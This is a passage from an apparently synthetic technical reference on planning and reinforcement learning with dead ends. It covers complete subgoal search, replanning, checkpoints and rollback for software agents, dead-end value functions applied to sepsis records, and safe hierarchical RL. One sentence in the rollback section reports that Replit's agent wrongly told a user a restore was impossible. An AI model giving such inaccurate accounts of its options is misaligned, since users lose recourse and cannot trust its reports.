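A planner can also backtrack part of the way by keeping a list of the exit states it has found and continuing from another when one leads nowhere. This corrects a bad choice among the available subgoals, but it doesn't help if the right subgoal is missing, which can easily happen when a neural network proposes the subgoals. If every solution passes through states that the network never proposes, the planner can try every proposal and still fail.

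Kujanpää, Pajarinen and Ilin (2023), in *Hybrid Search for Efficient Planning with Completeness Guarantees*, close this gap with what they call complete subgoal search. Their planner, HIPS-ε, extends an earlier one, HIPS, which learned to propose subgoals from expert solutions. In each state, HIPS-ε considers the proposed subgoals and also every state that a single action leads to. A parameter ε between 0 and 1 divides the probability between the two kinds of step:

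- If the network proposes s′ as a subgoal, π(s′ | s) = (1 − ε) × π_SG(s′ | s), where π_SG is the probability the network gives to that subgoal.
- If s′ is the result of a single action a, π(s′ | s) = ε × π_BC(a | s), where π_BC is the probability that a second network, trained to imitate the experts, gives to that action.

The probability π(n) of a point n in the search tree is the product of these values along the path to it. The planner always continues from the point with the lowest η(n) × g(n)/π(n), where g(n) is the number of steps in the tree and η(n) is a factor of at least 1 that depends on the estimated distance to the goal. The planner therefore delays unlikely paths but never rules them out.

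Completeness follows from this. Any solution is a sequence of N single actions, and because every action is available in every state, that sequence is also a path in the tree. Its probability is ε^N times the product of the imitation network's probabilities for the N actions. As long as none of these factors is zero, the path has a finite score, and the search reaches it or another solution after a finite number of steps. Without a distance estimate, the number of tree points the planner has to expand is at most

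N / (ε^N × π_BC(a₁ | s₀) × … × π_BC(a_N | s_{N−1})).

This bound can be very large. With ε = 0.001 and a ten-action solution, the factor ε^N alone multiplies it by 10³⁰. But the bound covers the case where the subgoals are useless throughout. If the solution needs only a single action to get past a gap and subgoals can guide the rest of the search, the factor of 1,000 applies only once.

An earlier proposal was to use single actions only when the subgoal search would otherwise fail, which amounts to letting ε shrink to zero. With infinitely many states, the network may keep generating new subgoals forever, so the planner never tries single actions. This doesn't happen on finite puzzles, and the rule was the best setting in two of the four test domains.

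The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved within a given number of expansions, with ε tuned for each kind of puzzle.

| Puzzle and planner | 50 | 100 | 200 | No limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sokoban, single actions only | 0.2 | 2.4 | 16.2 | 100 |
| Sokoban, subgoals only (HIPS) | 82.0 | 87.8 | 91.6 | 97.9 |
| Sokoban, both (HIPS-ε) | 84.3 | 89.5 | 93.1 | 100 |
| Sliding tiles, single actions only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100 |
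| Sliding tiles, subgoals only (HIPS) | 8.7 | 56.8 | 86.3 | 95.0 |
| Sliding tiles, both (HIPS-ε) | 18.5 | 69.5 | 93.8 | 100 |

The single actions let HIPS-ε solve puzzles that HIPS could not, and they also reduced the search on sliding-tile puzzles that HIPS solved by itself. On those puzzles, HIPS-ε needed 95.6 expansions on average, compared with 108.9 for HIPS.

The difference was largest when the puzzles no longer resembled the training examples. In Box-World, the player opens locks with colored keys, and some keys lead only to dead ends. When Kujanpää and colleagues added another misleading key and lengthened the dead-end paths, HIPS went from solving over 99% of puzzles to about 66%, while HIPS-ε still solved all of them. Larger values of ε worked better here, as expected when the proposed subgoals are worse.

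HIPS-ε's completeness guarantee assumes that every action has one outcome, that the planner has an accurate model and that a solution exists. When outcomes are random, a path through the tree is only one sequence of events that might happen. On the determinized s₀ problem, HIPS-ε would always find a path to the goal, but that path could go through u. This kind of completeness means finding a plan whenever P*(s₀) is above zero, which doesn't ensure a safe policy.

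The underlying idea carries over to random outcomes if the planner compares policies instead of paths. Suppose every ready-made way of reaching the subgoal in the s0 problem ends in u. A planner that chooses only among these can't do better than 0.5. If it can also choose single actions in every state, all policies are available again, and an exact method such as value iteration will find the policy that goes through v.

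### How often a search runs into dead ends

A dead end in a search only wastes time, but it can waste a lot. *What Matters in Hierarchical Search for Combinatorial Reasoning Problems?* (Zawalski, Góral and colleagues, 2024) compares subgoal planners with ordinary ones on 12×12 Sokoban boards with four boxes. All the planners learned from solved examples and used the same network to estimate the distance to the goal. The table shows the fraction of dead ends each planner encountered during its search.

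| Planner | Dead ends |
| --- | --- |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 22.0% |
| Best-first search | 18.5% |
| A* | 13.7% |
| kSubS, subgoals 4 steps ahead | 12.7% |
| kSubS, subgoals 8 steps ahead | 10.0% |
| AdaSubS, subgoals at several distances | 8.9% |

In 128 searches from identical boards, kSubS ran into dead ends in 3 cases and visited 118 states beyond them, or about 39 per case. Best-first search ran into dead ends in 18 cases and visited 4,431 states beyond them, or about 246 per case.

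Zawalski and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. The examples all end in success and contain no dead ends, so the network that estimates distances never learns to mark a dead end as bad. The network that proposes subgoals was trained only on steps that led to a solution, so it rarely proposes anything else. A planner that relies more on the subgoal network therefore avoids more dead ends. In one case where kSubS did enter a dead end, the only subgoal the network proposed was to free a box that was permanently stuck. No sequence of moves could achieve that subgoal, so the search dropped the branch.

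This seems to contradict the results on triangle tireworld, where subgoals led the agent into trouble far more often than plain UCT did, but those subgoals were landmarks. The Sokoban network proposes states from which experts went on to win, so its subgoals carry some information about what the agent can still achieve afterwards, which landmarks do not. The Sokoban planners also kept other branches open, whereas Serialized Iterated Width, which did badly in the same game, commits to each subgoal it reaches.

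A search that meets fewer dead ends may still take longer to find a solution. A* met fewer dead ends than best-first search because it gives some weight to the length of the path so far. But it usually worked best when that weight was small, since greedier search reached the goal sooner despite meeting more dead ends.

The two groups disagree about how fast HIPS-ε is. When Zawalski and colleagues counted every state a planner visits, including those on the way to a subgoal, HIPS and HIPS-ε generally failed to solve their problems within a reasonable budget. Kujanpää and colleagues report that HIPS-ε generally beat its rivals in expansions, steps taken and computing time. The disagreement doesn't affect the completeness proof, but anyone choosing a planner for its speed should measure total work on their own problems.

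### Planning again after a surprise

When an action has an unexpected outcome, the agent usually plans again from its current state, as FF-Replan does. If the problem has no dead ends, this is enough to reach the goal eventually, because the agent can always try again. The planner also doesn't have to prepare for outcomes that may never happen.

After an unexpected outcome, a subgoal planner can replan for the current subgoal or for the final goal. Suppose a traveler going abroad by train drops their passport on the way to the station. The subgoal "on the train" is as easy to reach as before, so a planner that replans only for that subgoal sends the traveler on to the border, where the missing passport becomes a problem. Replanning for the final goal would show immediately that the traveler has to turn back.

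Even planning for the final goal isn't always enough. Little and Thiébaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, asked which problems a replanner can handle and called the others "probabilistically interesting". The blog post *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* sums up their conditions informally:

1. There is more than one path from the start to the goal.
2. At some point where the paths part, the agent's choice of action affects which one it takes.
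3. Some dead end is avoidable, but not trivially. This means that, in a state on the way to the goal, one action is more likely to lead to the dead end than another, although both leave some chance of success.

Blocksworld with a gripper that sometimes drops blocks fails the third condition because a dropped block does no lasting harm. A problem in which every choice carries the same risk also fails it, because a better planner could not reduce that risk. The s0 problem meets all three conditions.

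In their smallest example, the climber, a person is on a roof and the ladder has fallen. Climbing down without it is quick but carries a 40% chance of a fatal fall. Calling for help takes longer, but someone is certain to put the ladder back. If climbing down takes one step and getting help takes two, the options compare as follows under the three determinizations that Little and Thiébaux examined.

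| Determinization | Cost of climbing | Cost of getting help | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep only the likeliest outcome | 1 | 2 | Climb |
| Keep every outcome, at a cost of 1 per action | 1 | 2 | Climb |
| Keep every outcome, at a cost of −ln(probability) | 0.51 | 0 | Get help |

FF-Replan uses the first two versions. With either one, the planner doesn't account for the danger, so it chooses the action that has a 40% chance of killing the climber. Replanning can't correct this choice, because nothing unexpected happens while the climber is still on the roof, and no plan can help after a fatal fall.

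The third version assigns higher costs to less likely outcomes. Adding these costs is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the plan with the lowest total cost is the single most likely history. This gives the right answer for the climber, so a problem can meet the three conditions and still be solved correctly by some determinization. The post therefore overstates the problem when it says that any planner that determinizes such a problem will do worse.

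But the most likely single history can also be a poor guide. On the first driving map, the short road takes three drives and the long one four, and each drive has a 0.5 probability of causing a flat tire. Any one history that reaches the goal therefore has probability 0.5³ = 12.5% on the short road and 0.5⁴ = 6.25% on the long road. The planner takes the short road, even though only two of its histories reach the goal, for a total of 25%, while all 16 histories on the long road do, for a total of 100%.

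### Preparing for surprises in advance

RFF, short for "robust FF", plans for some of the accidents before the agent moves. Teichteil-Königsbuch, Infantes and Kuter developed it, and it won the 2008 probabilistic planning competition. It works as follows:

1. Find a plan for the determinized problem and turn it into a partial policy, with one action for each state on the plan.
2. Simulate the policy many times in the real problem, and estimate how often the agent ends up in a state for which the policy has no action.
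3. If the estimate is below a chosen threshold, stop.
4. Otherwise, plan from the uncovered states, add the new plans to the policy, and go back to step 2.

In the example of Nau's robot from the start of this reference, the first plan takes the robot from d1 through d2 and d3 to d4, but with probability 0.2 the robot ends up at d5 instead. With a threshold of 0.25, RFF stops planning at this point and plans for d5 only if the robot ends up there. With a threshold of 0.1, RFF adds a plan from d5 to d4, so the policy covers every outcome.

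RFF can plan to a state that the policy already covers instead of all the way to the final goal. Such a state is usually much closer, and it is a safer subgoal than a landmark because the planner already has a route from that exact state to the goal and an estimate of how likely the agent is to leave that route.

If every covered state has a route to the goal under the policy and the chance of leaving the covered states is below 5%, the agent eventually reaches the goal at least 95% of the time. The estimate of that chance comes from simulation, so it has the same sampling error as any other success rate.

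However, extending a policy can't repair a bad first choice. If the first plan in the s0 problem goes through u, half of the runs end in d, and no plan leads out of d, so the planner has to change the action in s0. PR2 does this systematically by learning which actions to forbid. RFF is not guaranteed to find the policy with the highest probability of success.

### Undo and checkpoints in software agents

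Many actions can be undone on a computer but not in the physical world. From 2025 on, several research groups drew on this to let agents return to an earlier state when a language model chooses their actions, such as clicks on a website or commands in a terminal.

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Web Agents with Explicit Rollback Mechanisms*, observe that web agents usually move in one direction and struggle to recover from mistakes. They let the model itself decide to return to an earlier point in its browsing. This made the agents more effective and more efficient on two benchmarks of web tasks, Mind2Web-Live and WebVoyager, with and without extra training. In *Generator-Assistant Stepwise Rollback Framework for Large Language Model Agent*, Li and colleagues (2025) have one model act while an assistant checks each action and triggers a rollback when it finds an error. This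 improved results on three benchmarks.

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes an agent that goes back to a checkpoint but keeps a lesson from the failed attempt, because an agent that forgets why it went back may repeat the mistake. A checkpoint contains the agent's context (the text the model works from) and its working files. Restoring one deletes any files the abandoned attempt created and returns changed files to their old versions. In tests on ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory, the agent could take at most 100 steps and go back at most 20 times. The experiments used three language models of different sizes. Each model reviewed its own actions, so the method didn't depend on a stronger model to spot mistakes.

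When the test environment could not save its state, the system restarted the environment and repeated the earlier actions up to the checkpoint. This works if the same actions always have the same results. If ten actions each have a 95% chance of turning out as before, the replay ends in the right state only about 60% of the time.

An undo action can turn a dead end into an ordinary state. Suppose the agent in the s0 problem can get from d back to u. If the undo always works, the agent can keep trying and is certain to reach the goal. If the undo works 90% of the time and otherwise leaves the agent stuck for good, the chance of success from u satisfies V = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × V, so V is about 0.91. A mistake the agent fails to notice has the same effect as a failed undo.

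If the system saves a checkpoint only after each subgoal and deletes the previous one, the checkpoint saved in A includes the flat tire. A subgoal planner should therefore keep several earlier checkpoints, including one from before it started on the current subgoal.

*Planarian* (2026) gives two reasons for building rollback into the systems that agents run on. Agents searching for a solution need to try alternatives without the side effects of one attempt interfering with the next, and people need to repair the damage when an agent deletes the wrong files or corrupts a database. The paper argues that users, agents and the software that runs the agents should all be able to trigger a rollback, since any of them may be the first to detect a mistake.

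### What an agent can't take back

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's context from the state of the world. Software can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but it can restore the world only in part, and how much depends on the actions the agent took. The table follows this classification and adds the consequences for a planner.

| Kind of action | Example | What it means for the planner |
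| --- | --- | --- |
| Changes nothing | Reading a file | No need to undo it |
| Exactly reversible | Renaming a file | The agent can return to the same state |
| Compensable | Canceling an order for a fee | The agent reaches a different but acceptable state |
| Irreversible | Sending an email | The result may be unsafe or a dead end |

After compensating for an action, the planner still has to check that the final goal is reachable from the new state. For example, a cancellation fee may have used up the money needed for the next order.

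When an agent has a limited number of steps, the time and computation it has already used matter in deciding whether to go back. An agent that restores its files after 90 of 100 steps has only 10 left for the rest of the task. *Revisable by Design* leaves out time and computation already used, on the grounds that they are irrelevant to such decisions.

Checkpoints can restore only what is inside the system that saves them. Replit, a platform where AI agents write software, says its checkpoints include project files, configuration, the database, the conversation and the agent's memory. Restoring these would not reverse a payment to another company. A source quoted in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake* (2026) warns that bank transfers and other actions outside an organization's own systems are harder to undo. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* also notes that a checkpoint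 can't retract an email.

An agent also has to know that it can go back. IT Brew reports that Replit's agent wrongly told a user that a restore was impossible. The company responded by making the agent search the documentation first. Similarly, if a planner's model omits an undo action, a state that the agent could leave looks like a dead end.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, finds that rollback is the rarest capability in the systems it covers. It distinguishes between correcting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect on the outside world, which is the rarest. One reason is that a system can reverse the consequences of a bad record only if it logged which records it relied on when it took each action, and most systems don't log this.

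These distinctions can save a planner some work before it acts. If an agent in a safe state takes an action whose every outcome it is certain to be able to undo, every outcome is safe too, because the agent can return to where it was and follow a safe policy from there. The planner can therefore explore such actions freely, apart from the time they take, and reserve its dead-end tests, long simulations and requests for human approval for actions with an outcome the agent may not be able to undo.

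## Learning the risks when no model is given

The deletion algorithm and the tests built on it need a model that lists each action's possible outcomes. Without one, an agent has to learn from its own trials or records of what others did. Reinforcement learning is the study of this problem. The agent receives a numerical reward after each step and learns which actions lead to a high total reward.

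Dead ends make such learning difficult for two reasons. First, an agent that learns by trial and error discovers a dead end by entering it. Second, it often can't tell when it entered, because the run may continue for a long time before it visibly fails. The agent then has to work out which earlier step caused the failure.

### A separate value for bad endings

*Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) proposes learning this risk separately from the task. The agent learns a second value function alongside its ordinary one. The rewards for this second function are −1 when a run ends in an undesired final state and 0 for every other step, without discounting.

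Every run then has a total of −1 or 0, so the average total is minus the probability of a bad ending. Write Q_D(s, a) for this average when the agent takes action a in state s and afterwards acts as safely as possible. After each step from s to s′ with reward r, the agent updates its estimate:

Q_D(s, a) ← (1 − η) × Q_D(s, a) + η × (r + max Q_D(s′, b)),

where the maximum runs over the actions b available in s′, and η is a small step size. If s′ ends the run, the maximum is replaced by 0. The agent never has to estimate the transition probabilities themselves.

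In the s0 problem, the agent can learn that u is unsafe without anyone labeling it. Suppose every run that enters d eventually ends badly. The estimate for d then falls to −1, and the estimate for the only action in u settles around −0.5. "Short" also gets −0.5, while "long" stays at 0.

This works only without discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, a dead end that leads to a bad ending 100 steps later has a value of −0.37 instead of −1, so it looks less dangerous than u.

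The method also depends on failed runs reaching a bad ending. A car that drives around a trap forever never receives the −1, so its value is 0, the same as a safe state's. The designer can avoid this by ending such runs after a time limit and counting them as failures. The designer can also train a second function, Q_R, with a reward of +1 for a good ending and 0 otherwise. Its highest value in a state is P*, the best probability of reaching the goal, whether or not failed runs end. A subgoal planner could therefore use Q_R, trained on the final goal, to estimate the exit-state values W.

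### Deriving the cap

Fatemi and colleagues use Q_D to limit how often an exploring agent may try each action. They call a policy secure if, whenever an action has probability λ or more of leading to a dead end, the policy chooses it with probability at most 1 − λ. For example, if an action has an 80% chance of leading to a dead end, a secure policy chooses it at most 20% of the time.

The agent can't apply this rule directly, because it doesn't know where the dead ends are. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, show how Q_D supplies what is missing. A run that ends badly after action a in state s must do so in one of three ways:

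- The action leads to a dead end, with probability P_D.
- The action ends the run badly at once, with probability F_D.
- The action does neither, but the run later ends badly even though the agent acts as safely as it can, with probability M_D.

Therefore −Q_D(s, a) = P_D + F_D + M_D. Since M_D can't be negative, P_D + F_D ≥ λ implies −Q_D(s, a) ≥ λ, and so 1 + Q_D(s, a) ≤ 1 − λ. A policy π is then secure for every λ at once if it obeys

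π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a).

The cap is stricter than the rule it comes from. In the s0 problem, "short" leads to u, which is not a dead end, so P_D and F_D are both 0 and the rule places no limit on "short". But M_D is 0.5, so the cap allows "short" at most half the time. The proof discards the term that detects unsafe states.

*Secure Exploration For Reinforcement Learning* (Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri, 2020), a Microsoft patent application, describes the secure random walk, a simple explorer based on the cap. The explorer chooses each action with probability proportional to 1 + Q_D(s, a). All estimates start at 0, so every action is equally likely until experience lowers some of the estimates.

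Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri use the example of a bridge with a goal at the far end, where any step off the bridge leads to a dead end of random length. If one of two actions leaves the bridge at every step, a purely random explorer crosses a 10-step bridge about once in 1,000 attempts and a 25-step bridge about once in 34 million. In their tests, the secure random walk learned to cross a 25-step bridge in fewer than 3,000 runs, whereas they estimate that ordinary methods could need tens of millions.

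The cap makes exploration more efficient, but it doesn't make a policy safe. Even with exact values, the secure random walk takes the short route in the s0 problem a third of the time, so it fails in one run out of six. After learning, the agent should choose among the actions with the highest Q_D instead of sampling in proportion to the cap.

In some states, the agent also can't obey the cap. For example, the only action in u has a cap of 0.5, but the agent has to take it with probability 1. This can't happen in a safe state, because at least one action there has a cap of 1.

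### Finding dead ends in hospital records

Fatemi, Killian and colleagues applied the idea to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They could not let an algorithm experiment on patients, so they used the records of 19,611 intensive-care patients, 1,881 of whom died. For each four-hour step, a record lists 44 measurements and one of 25 treatments (five dose levels of intravenous fluid combined with five of a drug that raises blood pressure).

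They argue that such data are better suited to finding treatments to avoid than to finding the best one. To show that a treatment is best, a learner needs to know how all the alternatives would have turned out, but evidence that one treatment tends to end badly can be enough to advise against it.

One neural network summarizes a patient's history as a state. Two others estimate Q_D and Q_R for each treatment. The system raises a red flag on a treatment if Q_D is at most −0.25 and Q_R is at most 0.75. It flags a state if the median Q_D and median Q_R over all 25 treatments meet the same thresholds.

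Using the median rather than the maximum guards against the common error of judging a state safe because one treatment looks harmless by luck. Suppose every treatment carries a 50% risk of death and the data contain two cases of each. Each treatment then has a 25% chance that both patients survived. With 25 treatments, at least one is almost certain to look harmless, and taking the maximum would select it. However, with the median, a state with a single good treatment may look hopeless.

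On 2,942 patients kept out of training, the system flagged more than 12% of the treatments given to non-survivors 24 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. It classified 2.7% of non-survivors as already in a dead end up to 48 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. Because survivors greatly outnumber non-survivors, even a low false-positive rate can account for a substantial share of the flags. If the 12% and 0.6% applied to every test patient, about 34 flags would concern non-survivors and 16 would concern survivors.

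Fatemi and colleagues also compared 77 survivors and 74 non-survivors around their first flag. Both groups had similar values and severity scores before it, but their values diverged afterwards. The estimates began to fall 4 to 8 hours before the flag, and the treatments given had clearly lower values than the best five of the 25. Fatemi and colleagues take this as a sign that better treatments were available.

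This evidence doesn't establish that the flagged patients were in dead ends. A red flag means an estimated risk of death of at least 25%, whereas the theorem requires 100%. A flagged patient who survives was not in a dead end, and one who dies may not have been in one either, since another treatment might have worked. Doctors also tend to give stronger treatments to sicker patients, which can make a treatment look more harmful than it is. Fatemi and colleagues warn against treating the flags as exact, and they had not tested the system at another hospital or asked clinicians to review its advice.

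### Earlier warnings and better signals

In *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023) replace the average with the mean of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%. Their method, DistDeD, computes this mean from a learned distribution of totals for each action. The mean is never higher than the overall average, so the cap it gives is at least as strict. DistDeD also adds a training penalty that lowers the values of actions the data don't support.

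In a test on 6,188 sepsis patients from a newer version of the database, DistDeD gave warnings an average of about 10 hours earlier than the 2021 method. The table shows how well each version separated non-survivors from survivors, measured by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Version | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
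| Average outcome | 0.663 | 0.769 |
| Worst outcomes | 0.774 | 0.791 |

The penalty alone brings most of the improvement. With exact values, looking at the worst outcomes would add no information about risk, because every total is either −1 or 0. If an action has a 4% risk, the mean of its worst 10% of outcomes is −0.4, and if the risk is 10% or more, the mean is −1. The calculation only multiplies small risks by ten, so a lower threshold on Q_D would have the same effect. The remaining gain must therefore come from how the networks learn.

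Earlier warnings also mean more false alarms. DistDeD gave earlier warnings for patients who survived too, and Killian and colleagues let the user choose the balance between early warning and false alarms.

*medR* (2026) points out that a learner that sees only the final outcome can credit or blame a treatment for a result it didn't cause, since a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite the best care. In its tests on sepsis and ventilation, the policy trained on survival alone had the lowest return. *medR* instead rewards improvements in the patient's physiology and uses survival to check whether those rewards produce good policies. The check is needed because stable vital signs are a kind of subgoal, and a treatment that achieves them quickly may leave the patient worse off later.

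*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) addresses the opposite problem, too much caution. Many methods judge a state by what the current task policy would do there. If a robot's task policy always drives at full speed, these methods treat every state near a wall as a dead end, even though the robot could brake. Zhang and colleagues train a separate policy that ignores the task and only minimizes harm, and they judge a state by whether that policy could still avoid harm from there. The robot may then approach the wall as long as it can still brake in time. The resulting boundary separates dead ends from other states when every action has only one possible outcome. When outcomes are random, a designer also has to decide how much risk to accept.

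### Three ways for a subgoal to fail

In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a high-level policy proposes a subgoal every few steps and a low-level policy chooses the actions to reach it. The low-level policy usually earns a reward for getting closer to the subgoal, whatever happens afterwards. Both policies learn at the same time, so when an attempt fails, the learning algorithm must determine what to change.

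| Fault | What happens | What to change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe subgoal | The agent arrives but is in danger there, or can no longer reach the final goal | Choose another subgoal or define this one more narrowly |
| Unsafe path | The subgoal is harmless, but the agent comes to harm on the way | Change the route or the low-level policy |
| Unreachable subgoal | The agent stops short, unharmed | Choose a nearer subgoal or train the low-level policy further |

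A success rate alone can't distinguish these faults. The system has to record whether the agent reached the subgoal, whether it came to harm, and which happened first. Even then, a loss like the one in the s0 problem shows up only in a later stage.

Much of this work also uses "safe" differently from the rest of this reference. The agent receives a penalty for each step in a hazardous area, and the designer limits the average total penalty per run. Staying within the limit therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent avoids dead ends, and an agent that exceeds it may still reach the goal.

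### Steering subgoals away from danger

Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026), in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, treat the three faults with separate components. Their system, ITES, trains the high-level policy on four signals:

- An ordinary value estimates the reward from the task itself.
- A network that has learned which positions are a few steps apart penalizes subgoals that are too far away.
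- A cost model estimates the probability that the subgoal's position is safe, based on what the agent observes nearby.
- A safety critic estimates the total cost until the end of the run if the agent pursues this subgoal. Its weight rises while the estimate is above the limit and falls while it is below.

The cost model alone was not enough, because it allowed subgoals that were safe themselves but lay behind an obstacle, so the low-level policy had to find a long way around. The safety critic includes the cost of that detour and of what follows the subgoal.

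For the path, ITES learns a world model, a network that predicts the next state. During training, it uses this network to predict the low-level policy's next few steps, picks one of the predicted states at random and uses the cost model to check whether it is safe. Checking every predicted state made training less stable, partly because prediction errors build up.

The main tests used a four-legged robot in two mazes, where each step near a wall costs 1, and a robot arm that has to push an object past a hazardous area. The table compares ITES with SafeDreamer, a method with a world model but no subgoals. The results are averages over five training runs.

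| Task | Cost limit | ITES: success | ITES: cost | SafeDreamer: success | SafeDreamer: cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C-shaped maze | 25 | 88% | 15.2 | 0% | 13.0 |
| W-shaped maze | 200 | 35% | 183 | 0% | 216.3 |
| Pushing | 25 | 42% | 12.8 | 0% | 6.7 |

SafeDreamer's cost in the C-shaped maze was low because the robot mostly stood still. In the same maze, ITES had 42% lower costs than a hierarchical method that used only a safety critic, with similar success.

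Removing components in the C-shaped maze showed that the two levels affect cost differently. Safe subgoals greatly reduced it. Without the check on the path, costs varied more from run to run because the robot could still break the rules on its way to a safe subgoal.

The limits are loose. In the W-shaped maze, a robot may spend 200 of its 500 steps in the danger zone without exceeding the limit. Gorbov and colleagues write that ITES met the limits consistently across training runs, but the reported cost in the C-shaped maze, 15.2 ± 17.3, casts doubt on this. If the second number is the standard deviation across the five runs, at least one run must have exceeded the limit of 25, because five numbers between 0 and 25 with a mean of 15.2 can't be so spread out.

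### Recording failed subgoals as failures

Many hierarchical systems learn from failed attempts by relabeling them. If the agent aims for a place behind a wall and stops at the wall, the system stores the attempt as if the wall had been the target. The low-level policy learns from this how to reach the wall. But Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Strict Subgoal Execution*, argue that the high-level policy never learns that the original subgoal was a bad choice and keeps proposing it.

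Their system, SSE, plans a path of waypoints to each subgoal and stores three kinds of high-level record:

- If the agent reaches the subgoal, the record contains the reward collected on the way, and the run continues.
- If it fails, the record gives the subgoal a return of zero and treats the run as over, so the choice forfeits all future reward.
- If it fails after reaching at least one waypoint, a further record credits the last waypoint it reached.

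In the wall example, SSE stores the place behind the wall as a failure and the last waypoint before it as a success. It also penalizes connections between waypoints where the low-level policy often fails, so later paths avoid them. Hwang and colleagues report higher success rates and more efficient learning than earlier methods on a range of long tasks. After training, the agent often needs only one high-level decision to reach a single goal, even from far away.

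The records show where an attempt failed but not why. An attempt gets the same zero whether the agent fell over, hit a wall or ran out of time. This can make the high-level policy less safe. Suppose one route has two subgoals, each with an 80% chance of success per attempt, and failed attempts do no harm. An agent that keeps trying is certain to arrive. Another route has a single subgoal that works 70% of the time and otherwise leads to a dead end. If every failure counts as final, the first route scores 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and the second scores 0.7, so the agent chooses the second, even though it is the only one that can lead to a dead end.

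Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that strict records can make the agent too conservative, because it learns to avoid whole regions where it has failed. They add a separate exploration policy, which aims with equal probability for the final goal, the best-known subgoal or a rarely visited area.

### Removing subgoals that predict a collision

*Goal-conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Sample-efficient and Safe Autonomous Driving at Intersections* (Huang, 2025) rules out dangerous subgoals before the high-level policy chooses one. Each second, the candidate subgoals are 12 points on the car's possible routes, up to 20 meters ahead. For each point, a network predicts how the car and the five nearest vehicles will move during the next second if the car heads there. If the predicted paths collide, the system subtracts 10⁸ from that subgoal's score, which reduces the probability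 of choosing it to practically zero.

The predictions depend on the subgoal because other drivers respond to what the car does. They also cover the car's own movement, so the mask can reject a harmless destination if the low-level policy would drive there dangerously. The low-level policy has to stay the same while the network learns to predict its behavior, so Huang stops training the policy after 500 of the 2,000 training runs, starts training the predictor, and turns the mask on after run 800.

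The tests covered left turns, right turns and driving straight on in a simulator, with 50 traffic patterns for each.

| Version | Success | Collisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 94.7% | 3.3% |
| Predictions ignore the subgoal | 91.3% | 4.7% |
| Other cars assumed to keep their speed | 88.0% | 8.7% |
| No mask | 81.3% | 11.3% |
| Best method without subgoals | 74.0% | 10.0% |

These rates correspond to 5 collisions in 150 tests with the full system and 17 without the mask, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. Collisions fell from 7 to 5 when predictions could depend on the subgoal, but that difference could easily be luck. With 5 collisions in 150 tests, the full system's true collision rate could also be about 7%.

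The mask checks only one second ahead, so it can allow a subgoal that is already a dead end. Suppose a car travels at 10 meters per second toward an obstacle 15 meters away and can't steer around it. If it brakes at 5 meters per second squared, it needs 10 meters to stop. Driving to a subgoal 10 meters ahead at full speed causes no collision within the next second, but it leaves the car only 5 meters in which to stop.

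The mask also doesn't help when every subgoal looks dangerous. It then subtracts the same number from all 12 scores, which leaves their probabilities unchanged, so in theory the car chooses as if there were no mask. A graded estimate of risk would still let the car choose the least dangerous option.

### Errors where data are thin

The proofs behind Q_D assume exact values, but the systems in this section use estimates. The systems' results therefore support the claim that, on average, the agent fails or breaks the rules less often in situations like those it trained on. They don't give a bound for a particular state. The estimates are also least reliable in rare states, and an unusual exit state is likely to be one of these. For example, after 30,000 random steps of preparation, the cost model in ITES identified only 20–30% of the hazardous states in the C-shaped maze.

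An agent that underestimates a risk keeps taking the action and eventually corrects the estimate after some failures. Overestimating a risk can be a permanent mistake, because the agent avoids the action and collects no further evidence about it. In the secure random walk, for example, the agent never chooses an action whose estimate has reached −1 as long as any alternative looks better. Zhang and colleagues note that an agent can't correct such a bias without risking a violation.

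An overly cautious agent earns less reward. On a task where a simulated car collects rewards by reaching goals, with a cost limit of 40, SafeDreamer had a cost of 0 but a reward of only 6.6. ITES earned 18.3 at a cost of 21.7, which is still within the limit. Choosing an agent by violations alone would favor SafeDreamer, while choosing by reward alone could favor an agent that ignores the limit.

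In a simulator, the agent can safely retry an action it has ruled out. ITES and Huang's driving system both learned in simulation, where a collision only wastes time. On a real robot, even the 30,000 random steps might be unacceptable, and a designer would have to start from recorded data or a policy known to be reasonably safe. When the agent then reaches a state unlike any in its data, it can treat that state as unknown instead of relying on the network's estimate, and ask for help or take only actions it can undo.
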